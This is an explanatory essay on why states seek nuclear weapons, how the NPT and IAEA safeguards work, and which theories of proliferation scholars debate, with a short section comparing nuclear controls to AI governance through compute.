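# Why States Acquire Nuclear Weapons, How Fast They Succeed, and What This Is Taken to Teach About Governing AI

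## What a nuclear weapon requires and which states have built one

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have them today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that there were about 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, almost 86 per cent of them Russian or American. South Africa also built a few bombs but later dismantled them. About twenty other states explored getting nuclear weapons, and several spent years and a good deal of money trying, but none acquired one.

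Historians and political scientists have argued for decades about why so few states have built nuclear weapons and why some programmes took much longer than others. More recently, people who want to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have studied the same history, hoping to learn how a dangerous technology spreads and what slows it down.

### Fissile material and the two routes to it

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In a weapon, this chain reaction runs through the material in a tiny fraction of a second. The very few materials that can sustain it are called fissile materials, and in practice they are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Friederike Frieß and three colleagues explain in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter that no nuclear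 explosive works without them. States cannot mine them directly.

The uranium route starts from ore, in which only about 0.7 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules separate from the slightly lighter ones. Most power reactors run on fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium usually has more than 90 per cent. The same type of centrifuge can make both, so an enrichment plant is weak evidence of what its owner wants unless somebody checks what the plant produces.

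The plutonium route requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant. When uranium-238 in the reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons, some of it turns into plutonium, which stays inside the highly radioactive spent fuel until chemists separate it, a step called reprocessing. Both facilities also have civilian uses. In its 1968 safeguards document, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, described peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapon material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints the document in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

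A state that has the material still has to turn it into a weapon, using one of two basic designs. A gun-type weapon fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. An implosion weapon uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The United States dropped a gun-type bomb on Hiroshima and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

Designing a nuclear weapon takes real skill, but producing the fissile material takes most of the labour and industrial plant. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, employed about 125,000 people at some thirty sites, according to a lecture by the MIT historian David Kaiser (2020). It separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in some of the largest factories ever built. At Hanford, in Washington State, it ran huge reactors to make kilograms of plutonium, which laboratories had previously made in micrograms.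 Kaiser also studied dozens of post-war articles and speeches to see what Americans meant by "the atomic secret". Some scientists said there was none. Until late 1948, those who believed in one nearly always meant industrial capacity, such as knowing how to build working factories or how to get from an experimental reactor to a production reactor, rather than a formula that a spy could copy.

American officials reasoned early on that if material was the bottleneck, they could try to control it at the source. Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation* describes how the Manhattan Project sought the rights to all significant known deposits of uranium ore. Ore turned out to be too common for this control to last. Most later controls have concentrated on enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are much rarer.

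### Exploring, pursuing, possessing

There are several stages between having no interest in the bomb and owning one, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from where people draw the lines between them. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) defines three stages, drawing largely on work by the political scientist Philipp Bleek. A state "considers" nuclear weapons (the more usual term is "explores") when its leaders look into whether a bomb is possible and desirable, or build up relevant capabilities, without launching a dedicated programme. It "pursues" them when it has an active programme, and "possesses" them when it has a nuclear explosive device that it can deliver.

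On that last definition, a test explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient. Israel has never announced a test, but nobody seriously doubts that it has the bomb. India exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke 2006), which documents a much-used dataset, counts India as a nuclear state only from 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. The Our World in Data series does not count Belarus, Kazakhstan or Ukraine as possessors. Soviet weapons remained on their soil after 1991, but the three governments never had operational control of them.

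Nuclear latency is having the skills and facilities to build a bomb without having built one. Japan is the standard example. Frieß and her colleagues estimate that it owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, all of which is under international monitoring and most of which is stored in France and Britain. The 8.6 tonnes in Japan are more than their estimate of China's total military plutonium. Japan has had no weapons programme since 1945. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, wrote in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that about two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge.

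Jo and Gartzke use a much looser measure of latency, giving a state one point for each of seven resources or capabilities, including uranium deposits, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers and enough electricity. A country can score well on that index without owning any centrifuges. Latency also overlaps with pursuit, because Our World in Data's definition of pursuit includes a programme to obtain the ability to build weapons on short notice. A government that seeks only that ability can therefore be classed as latent or as pursuing weapons, depending on the definition used.

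The start of a programme is also hard to date. For the five official nuclear powers, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which the country's highest decision-maker authorised it. Other states usually keep such an order secret, so for them Jo and Gartzke use the year in which nuclear activity, such as building reactors or enrichment plants, noticeably increased. In South Africa, for example, the minister of mines allowed the Atomic Energy Board to investigate nuclear explosive devices in 1971. In 1974 the prime minister, John Vorster, told the board to develop the capability and look for test sites. Jo and Gartzke choose 1971, but their rule for the official powers would give 1974. South Africa had its first weapon in 1979, so the programme took eight years by the first date and five by the second.

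The totals vary for similar reasons. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, though another published summary of the paper gives 16 launches. Jo and Gartzke list 21 states with programmes. They leave out Egypt, which never got the large reactors it needed, and Australia, which took part in Britain's programme without having its own. Ariel Levite, however, includes Egypt among the countries that tried and gave up, along with Canada, Italy, Norway and Switzerland. Only the figure of ten possessors is firm. Sagan's *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), a review of the literature, warns that uncertainty about whether these data are accurate and complete causes problems for the research built on them.

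Researchers still rely heavily on these classifications. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way sorted countries into not interested, exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Analysts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, took those labels as the "truth" against which they scored their own predictions. If a label is wrong, a correct prediction can be scored as an error.

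### The states that tried

The table below lists the ten states that built nuclear weapons, then the main programmes that ended without producing one, and finally Iran, whose case is unresolved. The route listed is the one the state first relied on or made the most progress with. Most of the larger arsenals later included both materials.

| State | Route to fissile material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
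| United States | Uranium and plutonium | First weapons in 1945 |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | Plutonium first | First test in 1949 |
| United Kingdom | Plutonium first | First test in 1952 |
| France | Plutonium first | First test in 1960 |
| China | Uranium first | First test in 1964 |
| Israel | Plutonium | Probably a first device by 1967; never declared |
| India | Plutonium | Test explosion in 1974; usable weapons by the late 1980s |
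| Pakistan | Uranium first | Capability by the late 1980s; tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | Plutonium first, uranium later | First test in 2006 |
| South Africa | Uranium | First weapon in 1979; gave up its arsenal from 1990 |
| Germany | Research on reactors and enrichment | Ended with defeat in 1945 |
| Japan | Uranium | Ended with defeat in 1945 |
| Sweden | Plutonium | Gave up in the late 1960s |
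| South Korea | Plutonium | Joined the NPT in 1975 after American guarantees |
| Taiwan | Plutonium | Renounced reprocessing in 1976 under outside pressure |
| Yugoslavia | Plutonium | Halted in the 1960s, revived, ended in 1987 |
| Romania | Plutonium | Ended after the fall of Ceaușescu in 1989 |
| Argentina | Uranium and plutonium | Ended by joint declaration with Brazil in 1990 |
| Brazil | Mainly uranium | Ended by joint declaration with Argentina in 1990 |
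| Iraq | Plutonium first, then uranium | Israel bombed a reactor in 1981; UN inspectors destroyed the programme after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Libya | Uranium | Gave up in 2003 |
| Syria | Plutonium (suspected) | Israel bombed a reactor in 2007 |
| Iran | Uranium | Organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the IAEA; unresolved |

These programmes ended in different ways. Germany's and Japan's ended with defeat in the Second World War, and Romania's ended when its dictator was overthrown. Argentina and Brazil stopped after reaching a settlement with each other, and South Korea stopped after receiving American guarantees of protection. Sweden chose to stop even though it had the industry to continue.

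South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six, according to Robichaud. President F. W. de Klerk decided in November 1989 to stop making them, and in February 1990 he ordered officials to end the programme and dismantle the weapons. South Africa had dismantled all of them by the time it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

Iran is harder to classify. According to *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times in November, the IAEA puts Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent at 972 pounds, about 440 kilograms. Uranium at 60 per cent is a short technical step from weapon grade. The agency has not been able to verify the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The two countries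 attacked Iran again in February 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said that the material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has one. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition. Under Article I, these states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state make them. All the other members promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and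 the nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iran is still a member, but Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that the Iranian parliament was openly discussing withdrawal in mid-November 2026.

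The IAEA checks the promise through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The IAEA reports that in 2023 its staff carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, checked 26,000 seals on material and equipment, and kept 1,376 surveillance cameras running. The treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards agreements, but all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspection, according to the Arms Control Association.

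The safeguards system relies on states' declarations, so it is weakest at detecting activity they do not declare. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol applies only in states that accept it, and 142 had done so by 2023.

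The treaty also lets members enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium for civilian purposes, so a member can come close to building a bomb while fully complying, and inspectors cannot prevent this. Robichaud thinks a patient cheater would probably succeed. If so, the treaty depends a good deal on most members not wanting the bomb in the first place. How far the treaty also changes what they want is disputed.

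### Why people compare AI with the bomb

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers through training, which means adjusting them repeatedly against huge amounts of data. Training takes compute, the processing power of many thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far less compute for any single task. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers therefore guard the weights closely and sell access over the internet, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download. Even when the weights are guarded, a competitor can ask a strong model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it passes on part of the stronger model's ability without copying its weights.

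The comparison with nuclear technology became common in 2023. In May, the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability). Part of the comparison is about how much harm AI could do. That same spring, many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

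Robichaud argues that controls work when they concentrate on the ingredient that is hardest to get. For the bomb, that is fissile material. For AI, it is most likely compute, because the large clusters of chips needed for training are expensive and outsiders can find them. He cautions that nuclear inspectors know which activities are dangerous and how to monitor them, whereas there was no such agreement about AI when he wrote. Another difference is that files, unlike plutonium, can be copied.

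What this history can teach about AI depends on what happened and why, and contemporaries were often badly wrong about both. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight states that might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that 15 to 25 states could have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Four of McNamara's eight eventually built a weapon. The other four could have built one but did not, while Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, did. Earlier, in 1949, American intelligence had put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within months. Nobody had doubted that Stalin wanted the bomb, but the analysts misjudged how quickly he would get it. Whether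 a state tries to build the bomb and how fast it succeeds are separate questions, and a good answer to the first may help little with the second.

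## The view that threats drive states to build the bomb

In the mid-1990s most American policymakers and scholars of international relations believed that states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in another way, and that states without such a threat are content to go without them. Scott Sagan (1996) called this the security model in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*. He thought it inadequate, but he first set it out as its supporters would.

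### Self-help and the chain reaction

The model comes from neorealism, a school of thought about international politics. Neorealists start from anarchy, by which they mean only that no authority stands above states to protect them from attack. Kenneth Waltz, the school's leading figure, wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), "Self-help is the principle of action in an anarchic order."

A state can match a rival's strength by building up its own forces, which neorealists call internal balancing, or by finding allies, which they call external balancing. Waltz thought internal balancing more reliable, because states misjudge their own relative strength less often than they misjudge coalitions. Nuclear weapons make allies look even less dependable, because a government that fires them to protect an ally may be choosing its own destruction. Waltz agreed with the French president Charles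 de Gaulle that only a national government can be trusted with that choice. The bomb also suits a country that would lose a conventional war, because it can deter an attack by threatening punishment even if it couldn't win.

Sagan describes how this reasoning produces a chain reaction. When one state builds a bomb to match its main rival, it becomes a nuclear threat to another state, which then needs a bomb too. During the Second World War, none of the major powers was sure nuclear weapons were possible, but each knew the others might be working on them. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told the heads of the Soviet programme that "the balance has been destroyed" and that a bomb would remove a great danger. Britain and France built bombs to counter the Soviet Union, partly because they found America's promise to defend them less credible once Soviet weapons could reach American cities. China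 built them to counter the United States, India to counter China, and Pakistan to counter India.

Weak states that cannot build a bomb have to rely on a security guarantee, a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them. Other states give up the bomb because the threat recedes. President de Klerk of South Africa told parliament in 1993 that the build-up of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975 and his country's isolation had made a deterrent seem necessary. By the time he ended the programme, there was a ceasefire in Angola and the Cold War was over. Supporters of the model also point out that Argentina and Brazil, which renounced the bomb together in 1990, had not fought each other since 1828. They argue that states join the NPT for security too. Each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but its neighbours would probably follow, so it settles for a treaty that keeps all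 of them from having the bomb and gives warning if one cheats.

On this logic, policy can slow the spread of nuclear weapons but never stop it. Waltz expected the spread to be slow. He counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, including India and Israel, and thought there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen. Self-help alone doesn't explain why the spread has been slow, because every state exists under anarchy and far more than ten have had frightening neighbours.

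### Willingness and opportunity

In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) tried to repair the theory by accounting for the other states involved. A bomb makes its owner safer, but it also weakens the owner's enemies and may draw its allies into a war. Both enemies and allies can influence whether the programme is completed.

A state must first be willing to build a bomb, and it goes ahead only if the security it would gain outweighs the cost of the programme. For that to be the case, it must face a grave threat and have no ally it can rely on to deal with that threat.

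The state also needs the opportunity to build the bomb. This takes years, during which an enemy can launch a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. The enemy will do so if war would harm it less than living with the new bomb. A state that expects this may give up before the enemy attacks or even issues a public warning. In principle, a state could avoid a strike by building its bomb in complete secrecy and then announcing it, but Debs and Monteiro find no case in which a state that would otherwise have been attacked managed this.

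Conventional strength affects both conditions, in opposite directions. A strong state gains less from a bomb, but its enemies would suffer more if they attacked it. A weak state has the most to gain from a bomb but is the least likely to be left alone long enough to build one. Allies also have opposing effects. An ally makes an attack on its protégé more dangerous, which helps the protégé to build a bomb, but it may also make the protégé feel safe enough not to want one.

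The decision to strike can be written as an inequality. The rival attacks when

C < p × L

where C is what the war would cost the rival, p is the chance that the programme will succeed if left alone, and L is the loss the rival would suffer if it did. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that L is 100 and p is 0.6. The rival's expected loss is then 60, so it attacks if war would cost it 40 and holds back if war would cost it 75. Suppose also that a weapons programme costs the state itself 20. The table applies these invented figures to five imaginary states.

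| Imaginary state | Expected security gain from a programme costing 20 | Rival's cost of war, against an expected loss of 60 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious enemy | 5 | No rival | Does not want the bomb |
| Threatened, weak, no ally | 70 | 40 | Wants it, but would be attacked |
| Threatened, weak, ally it half trusts | 35 | 75 | Builds it |
| Threatened, weak, ally it fully trusts | 10 | 120 | Does not want it |
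| Threatened, strong, no ally | 30 | 90 | Builds it |

Debs and Monteiro find only two routes to the bomb in the historical record. In both, the state faces a grave threat. It also has either conventional strength or an ally whose protection is real but doubtful. Most states have no threat serious enough to justify the expense, and many of the rest either trust their protector or are too vulnerable to finish a bomb. The theory therefore predicts few nuclear states even in a dangerous world.

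The inequality also shows why timing and uncertainty matter. If the programme has only a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected loss from it falls to 30, and a rival that would lose 40 by going to war will wait. If the rival would lose only 5, it will attack whenever the programme's chance of success is better than one in twenty. Debs and Monteiro think this helps explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over a weapons programme that did not exist. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a strike fails, which would make attacking less attractive.

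Waltz wrote in 2003 that no country had been able to stop another that was determined to go nuclear. If Debs and Monteiro are right, this is weaker evidence against prevention than it seems, because states that expected to be stopped tended to give up, and so would not count as determined.

### China's decision in 1955

Monteiro and Debs (2014) had tested an earlier version of the theory in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* and published an appendix with their coding of each case. For every programme they list the state's adversaries and its nuclear-armed allies. They also divide the state's score on a standard index of national power by its adversaries' score, using the last three years of the programme where they have the data.

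They date China's programme from 1955 to 1964 and list the United States and Taiwan as its adversaries and the Soviet Union as its formal ally. They put China's relative power at 0.50, meaning it had about half the combined power of its two adversaries.

The evidence that China was willing is good. The United States had made nuclear threats at the end of the Korean War in 1953 and again during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. Mao authorised a full-scale weapons programme in 1955, which is consistent with a response to American threats. China had a nuclear-armed ally at the time, the Soviet Union, but Sagan calls Moscow irresolute, so Mao plausibly doubted Soviet protection.

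China's opportunity is harder to assess. Monteiro and Debs code the Soviet Union as China's ally in 1964 because the two had fought on the same side in Korea and their defence treaty was still in force. In the appendix they date the split between Moscow and Beijing to shortly after China got the bomb, but in the book they date it to the late 1950s and say that the loss of Soviet support made the American threat worse. China had a protector throughout the programme if the later date is right, but an earlier split would have left it exposed for the last few years, when a strike would have been most tempting and American officials were considering one.

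The earlier date is consistent with the theory if China counts as strong enough to defend itself without an ally. Debs and Monteiro count the Soviet Union as such a state, though it scored only 0.55 against the United States in the late 1940s. But if China counts too, it fits the theory whether or not it had a protector, so its success is weak evidence for the part about protectors.

### Pakistan's decision in 1972

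Pakistan sought a bomb more than two years before India tested one in 1974, contrary to the simple version of the chain reaction, in which the Indian test made Pakistan want its own. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them?* recounts that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's new leader, gathered the country's nuclear experts in the city of Multan in January 1972 and reportedly urged them to produce a fission bomb within three years.

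Before the meeting, Pakistan faced a conventional threat. In 1971 India had gone to war with Pakistan and helped its eastern half break away as Bangladesh. Sagan suggests in a footnote that Pakistan, like Israel, may have been responding to an enemy's conventional forces. India's nuclear test then made Pakistan's existing programme more urgent.

Monteiro and Debs date the programme from 1972 to 1990 and list India as the adversary, the United States as a formal ally and relative power as 0.18. Pakistan was much weaker than India, and its ally had not saved it from losing half the country. This is close to the third row of the table above. Bhutto said in 1974 that if Pakistan were satisfied with its conventional arms, it would not risk its economy on a nuclear programme. This is what the theory predicts, although a leader who wanted American weapons had good reason to say it whether or not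 it was true.

The American alliance also has to explain why India let Pakistan finish its bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*, the Ford and Carter administrations both failed to talk Pakistan out of its programme. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington needed Pakistan's help. CIA analysts, in reports the Archive has also published, thought that Pakistani officials now believed the United States was reconciled to their bomb. So Pakistan had a protector through the 1980s, and Debs and Monteiro argue that it hurried because it doubted the protection would last. The coding cannot show whether Indian leaders held back from a strike because they feared the American reaction, since a treaty and a power ratio are not evidence of what those leaders were thinking.

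The 1972 decision is also hard to attribute to the defeat alone, because Bhutto had wanted the bomb for years. As a minister in 1965 he had said that Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves, or go hungry, to get it. Ayub Khan, who then ruled the country, refused because he thought a programme would waste money and alienate the Western allies who were arming Pakistan. He also believed that an ally would supply a bomb if India ever built one. By 1972 Pakistan had suffered a catastrophic defeat and Bhutto had come to power. These changes came within weeks of each other, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

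### The threatened states that abstained

Several states have faced serious threats without acquiring nuclear weapons. West Germany stood on the front line of the Cold War, South Korea faces a nuclear-armed North, Taiwan faces a nuclear-armed China, and Iraq under Saddam Hussein had several dangerous enemies. These cases are hard to explain if threats drive proliferation, and they are one reason scholars began in the 1980s to look for explanations other than security.

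Debs and Monteiro reply that a threat is necessary but not sufficient for a state to build the bomb. They argue that South Korea stopped because the United States strengthened its security guarantee, that Taiwan and West Germany stopped because they could not risk losing American protection, and that Iraq was weak and had no protector.

Their coding supports this reply. It contains ten programmes by states that had an identified enemy and no nuclear-armed ally. The United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, with relative power scores of 2.08 and 0.55. Seven other programmes, in Iran, Iraq, Libya, Switzerland, Syria and twice in Yugoslavia, had scores of 0.09 or less, and none has produced a weapon. The tenth, Algeria's, failed despite a score of 0.82. A weak state getting the bomb without a protector would directly contradict the theory, and that has not happened.

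It is less certain that those seven programmes failed for the reason the theory gives. Monteiro and Debs report no Soviet threat against the Swiss or Yugoslav programmes. They can reasonably answer that a credible threat need not be spoken, but then a state deterred by an unspoken threat looks the same as one that lost interest or ran out of competent engineers.

The measure of power is also crude. It gives Egypt a score of 4.45 against Israel at the end of Egypt's programme in 1967, the year Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. It gives North Korea 0.45 against South Korea and the United States combined, which is hard to believe. An index like this reflects a country's size better than its ability to win a war, which is what matters to a rival planning a preventive strike.

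### Finding a threat for every decision

Sagan's main complaint is that scholars too often see that a state built the bomb and then work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. If a state gave up the bomb, they look for the threat that must have faded. Almost every government has some enemy whose behaviour has recently become better or worse, so the search nearly always succeeds. Leaders' own explanations don't help much, because any leader who has spent a fortune on nuclear weapons will want to say that the national interest required them.

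A theory can avoid this problem by ruling out some outcomes in advance, as Debs and Monteiro's does. It predicts that no state without a grave threat will get the bomb, even if it badly wants prestige or has mastered the technology. Brazil is their best example. By the 1980s it could enrich uranium, and in 1984 its air force proposed a nuclear explosion to mark the end of military rule. President Figueiredo refused, fearing the reaction abroad and seeing no gain in security. The navy minister at the time said that building a bomb would be stupid because Brazil faced no threats. Monteiro and Debs also decide who counts as an ally by applying fixed rules to treaties and past crises, which leaves them less room to adjust a case to fit the theory.

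They have no such rule for threats. They define an adversary as a country that the state itself saw as a direct threat that could warrant nuclear weapons, and they rely on historians' work to identify these countries. So they have to judge a government's motives before they can code the threat that is supposed to explain those motives. They list no adversary for Argentina or Brazil, although many writers have treated the two as nuclear rivals. For South Africa they list Angola, which they rate at about a seventh of South Africa's power. There are arguments for each choice. Angola, for example, had Soviet arms and Cuban troops behind it. But if they had coded Argentina as Brazil's adversary and decided that Angola was no grave danger to South Africa, the pattern would look much less tidy.

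Assessing an ally's reliability also requires judgement. The appendix codes France and West Germany almost identically, with the Soviet Union as adversary, Britain and the United States as formal allies, and relative power of 0.19 and 0.22, yet only France built the bomb. Debs and Monteiro explain that France had aims abroad that the United States did not share, and that a German bomb would have alarmed Moscow enough to make Washington fear a war. This is probably right, but somebody predicting French and German behaviour in 1955 would have needed to know it and could not have learned it from the coding.

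Sagan's remedy is to examine how governments actually made their decisions, and India shows why this matters. Debs and Monteiro argue that India tested a device in 1974 because it feared China and could not rely on Soviet protection. A government in that position might have been expected to rush to build a bomb after China's 1964 test, or to try hard to secure the protection of a nuclear-armed state. American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test a device within four or five years, but Sagan finds no evidence of a crash programme, and India's test came ten years after China's. Indian officials also did not consistently seek a guarantee. They turned down bilateral promises as incompatible with non-alignment, refused to consider foreign bases, and publicly questioned whether any guarantee could be believed.

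## The view that leaders, domestic politics and status decide

India's ten-year delay is easier to understand if Indians were arguing about whether to build a bomb. Sagan offers two alternatives to the security model, one based on domestic politics and the other on norms, meaning shared beliefs about how a proper state behaves. Other political scientists have focused on the leader who makes the decision. All of these scholars accept that states face threats, but they think the same threat can lead different governments to different decisions.

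### The bomb's supporters inside the state

Whether or not a bomb makes a country safer, some people there will gain from building it. State laboratories get money, prestige and interesting work. Part of the armed forces, often the air force, gets a new role, and politicians may win votes. In Sagan's domestic politics model, the idea usually starts with laboratory scientists, who find sponsors in the armed forces. Together they persuade ministers that the foreign threat is grave and the weapon affordable. Ministers find it hard to disagree because the programme's supporters control much of the information. These supporters can use a new threat to win approval for a bomb they already wanted.

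Realists reply that these interests settle only details, such as how many missiles to buy, and that when a rival gets the bomb, everyone soon agrees on the need to match it. If the realists are right, a new threat should produce agreement, generals should help plan the weapon, and a state should give up its bomb when the danger passes. If the domestic model is right, officials should quarrel, military plans may come after the weapon, and a state should change course when its government does. Sagan concedes that nobody has a well-developed theory of when the bomb's supporters win, so the model is better at explaining past decisions than at forecasting new ones.

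### India, 1964 to 1974

The security explanation is that India was responding to China's 1964 test, two years after the two countries fought a war. On this view, India then held back from deploying weapons so that it could deter China without provoking its other neighbours.

Sagan instead describes a long quarrel. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed a bomb, partly because of estimates that an arsenal would cost $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that India could have a bomb in 18 months and fifty of them for less than $21 million. His figure left out the reactors, the separation plants and the cost of taking scientists off other work. Shastri eventually compromised and let the commission prepare in secret, so that it could carry out a "peaceful" explosion within six months of a political decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai,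 opposed all nuclear explosives and stopped the work. After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi, who had been prime minister since 1966.

Gandhi approved the test with advice from a few aides and scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their war plans. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. Canada immediately cut off nuclear assistance, and the government was unprepared for this, which suggests it had decided in haste. A recession, riots and a split in the ruling party had pushed Gandhi's support to a record low, and her government was breaking a railway strike. In the month after the test, her support rose by a third.

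This doesn't prove that she tested the device to win votes. She asked no questions at the crucial meetings and gave no reasons. She later denied any domestic motive, though she admitted that the test would have been useful for elections. The polling institute that measured her recovery attributed it to the crackdown on the strike as well as the bomb. The Chinese test also matters on either reading, because it started the debate that led to the scientists' project. But it cannot easily explain why one official was able to stop the work, or why India exploded a device in 1974 rather than 1968, timing that the domestic reading explains better.

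### South Africa's bomb and its end

South Africa's nuclear explosives programme began before the Cuban intervention in Angola that President de Klerk said made a deterrent necessary. Sagan points out that South African scientists secretly tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974. Prime Minister Vorster approved a small number of explosive devices later that year, and the Cubans intervened in October 1975. South African scientists said the original purpose was peaceful explosions, which the mining industry hoped to use. Senior officials said that nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. Armscor, the military's engineering organisation, took over in 1978 and redesigned it.

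South Africa's strategy for using the weapons was also odd. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it planned to reveal its arsenal, and if necessary drop a bomb over the ocean, hoping to shock the United States into intervening. Sagan thinks carrying out the plan might have made the Americans less willing to help, and suspects that officials invented a military purpose for devices they already had.

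Sagan also gives a domestic explanation for South Africa's dismantling of its nuclear weapons. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling them as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. Officials took the weapons apart before international inspectors could watch, and burned the designs and the records of past decisions before announcing that the programme had existed. Sagan infers that the government feared the weapons would pass to the African National Congress, which was likely to come to power, and perhaps also that white extremists would seize them.

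The dates support him less here. The agreement on independence for neighbouring Namibia came in 1988, and by 1989, before de Klerk took office, the risk of a Soviet-backed attack had fallen very low. The burned papers are weak evidence too, because a government that no longer needed its bombs would also have reason to destroy the designs. The domestic explanation is therefore stronger for why the programme began than for why it ended.

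### Leaders who need foreign markets

Etel Solingen argues, in a 1994 article and her book *Nuclear Logics* (2007), that leaders' nuclear choices depend on which supporters keep them in office. Some leaders depend on banks, exporters and others who need access to foreign markets. A bomb programme costs money and risks sanctions, so these leaders have good reason to avoid one. Leaders who rely on inward-looking supporters have less to lose, and can use the bomb to stir up nationalism. Two states facing similar threats should therefore behave differently if their leaders have different supporters.

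Sagan applies this argument to Argentina and Brazil. During the 1980s, new civilian governments in both countries, which favoured open economies, gave up nuclear programmes that the military and the atomic industry had run largely in their own interests. Argentina did so even though it had lost the Falklands War in 1982 to Britain, a nuclear power, which on the security view should have made it want a bomb more.

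Argentina may have had no bomb programme to give up, though. In *Identity, Emotions, and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2021) recalls going to Buenos Aires expecting to confirm that the military government of 1976–83 had wanted the bomb. A senior nuclear official gave him a box of secret papers from the period, including minutes of high-level meetings and detailed budgets, which convinced him that the government had not wanted it. If he is right, Solingen's argument may still explain why Argentina opened its nuclear industry to inspection, but it cannot explain why Argentina gave up a bomb programme, because there was none.

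### The bomb as a mark of status

In Sagan's norms model, states seek nuclear weapons because their leaders believe that a modern state has them. Sagan thinks Malawi, Nepal and Myanmar set up national airlines for the same reason, and not because the airlines made economic sense. The model predicts that nuclear weapons will attract states when they bring respect, and that their appeal can change while the threats stay the same. A nuclear test admitted a country to an exclusive club in the 1960s, but by the 1990s, after a quarter of a century of the NPT, it was more likely to make the country an outcast.

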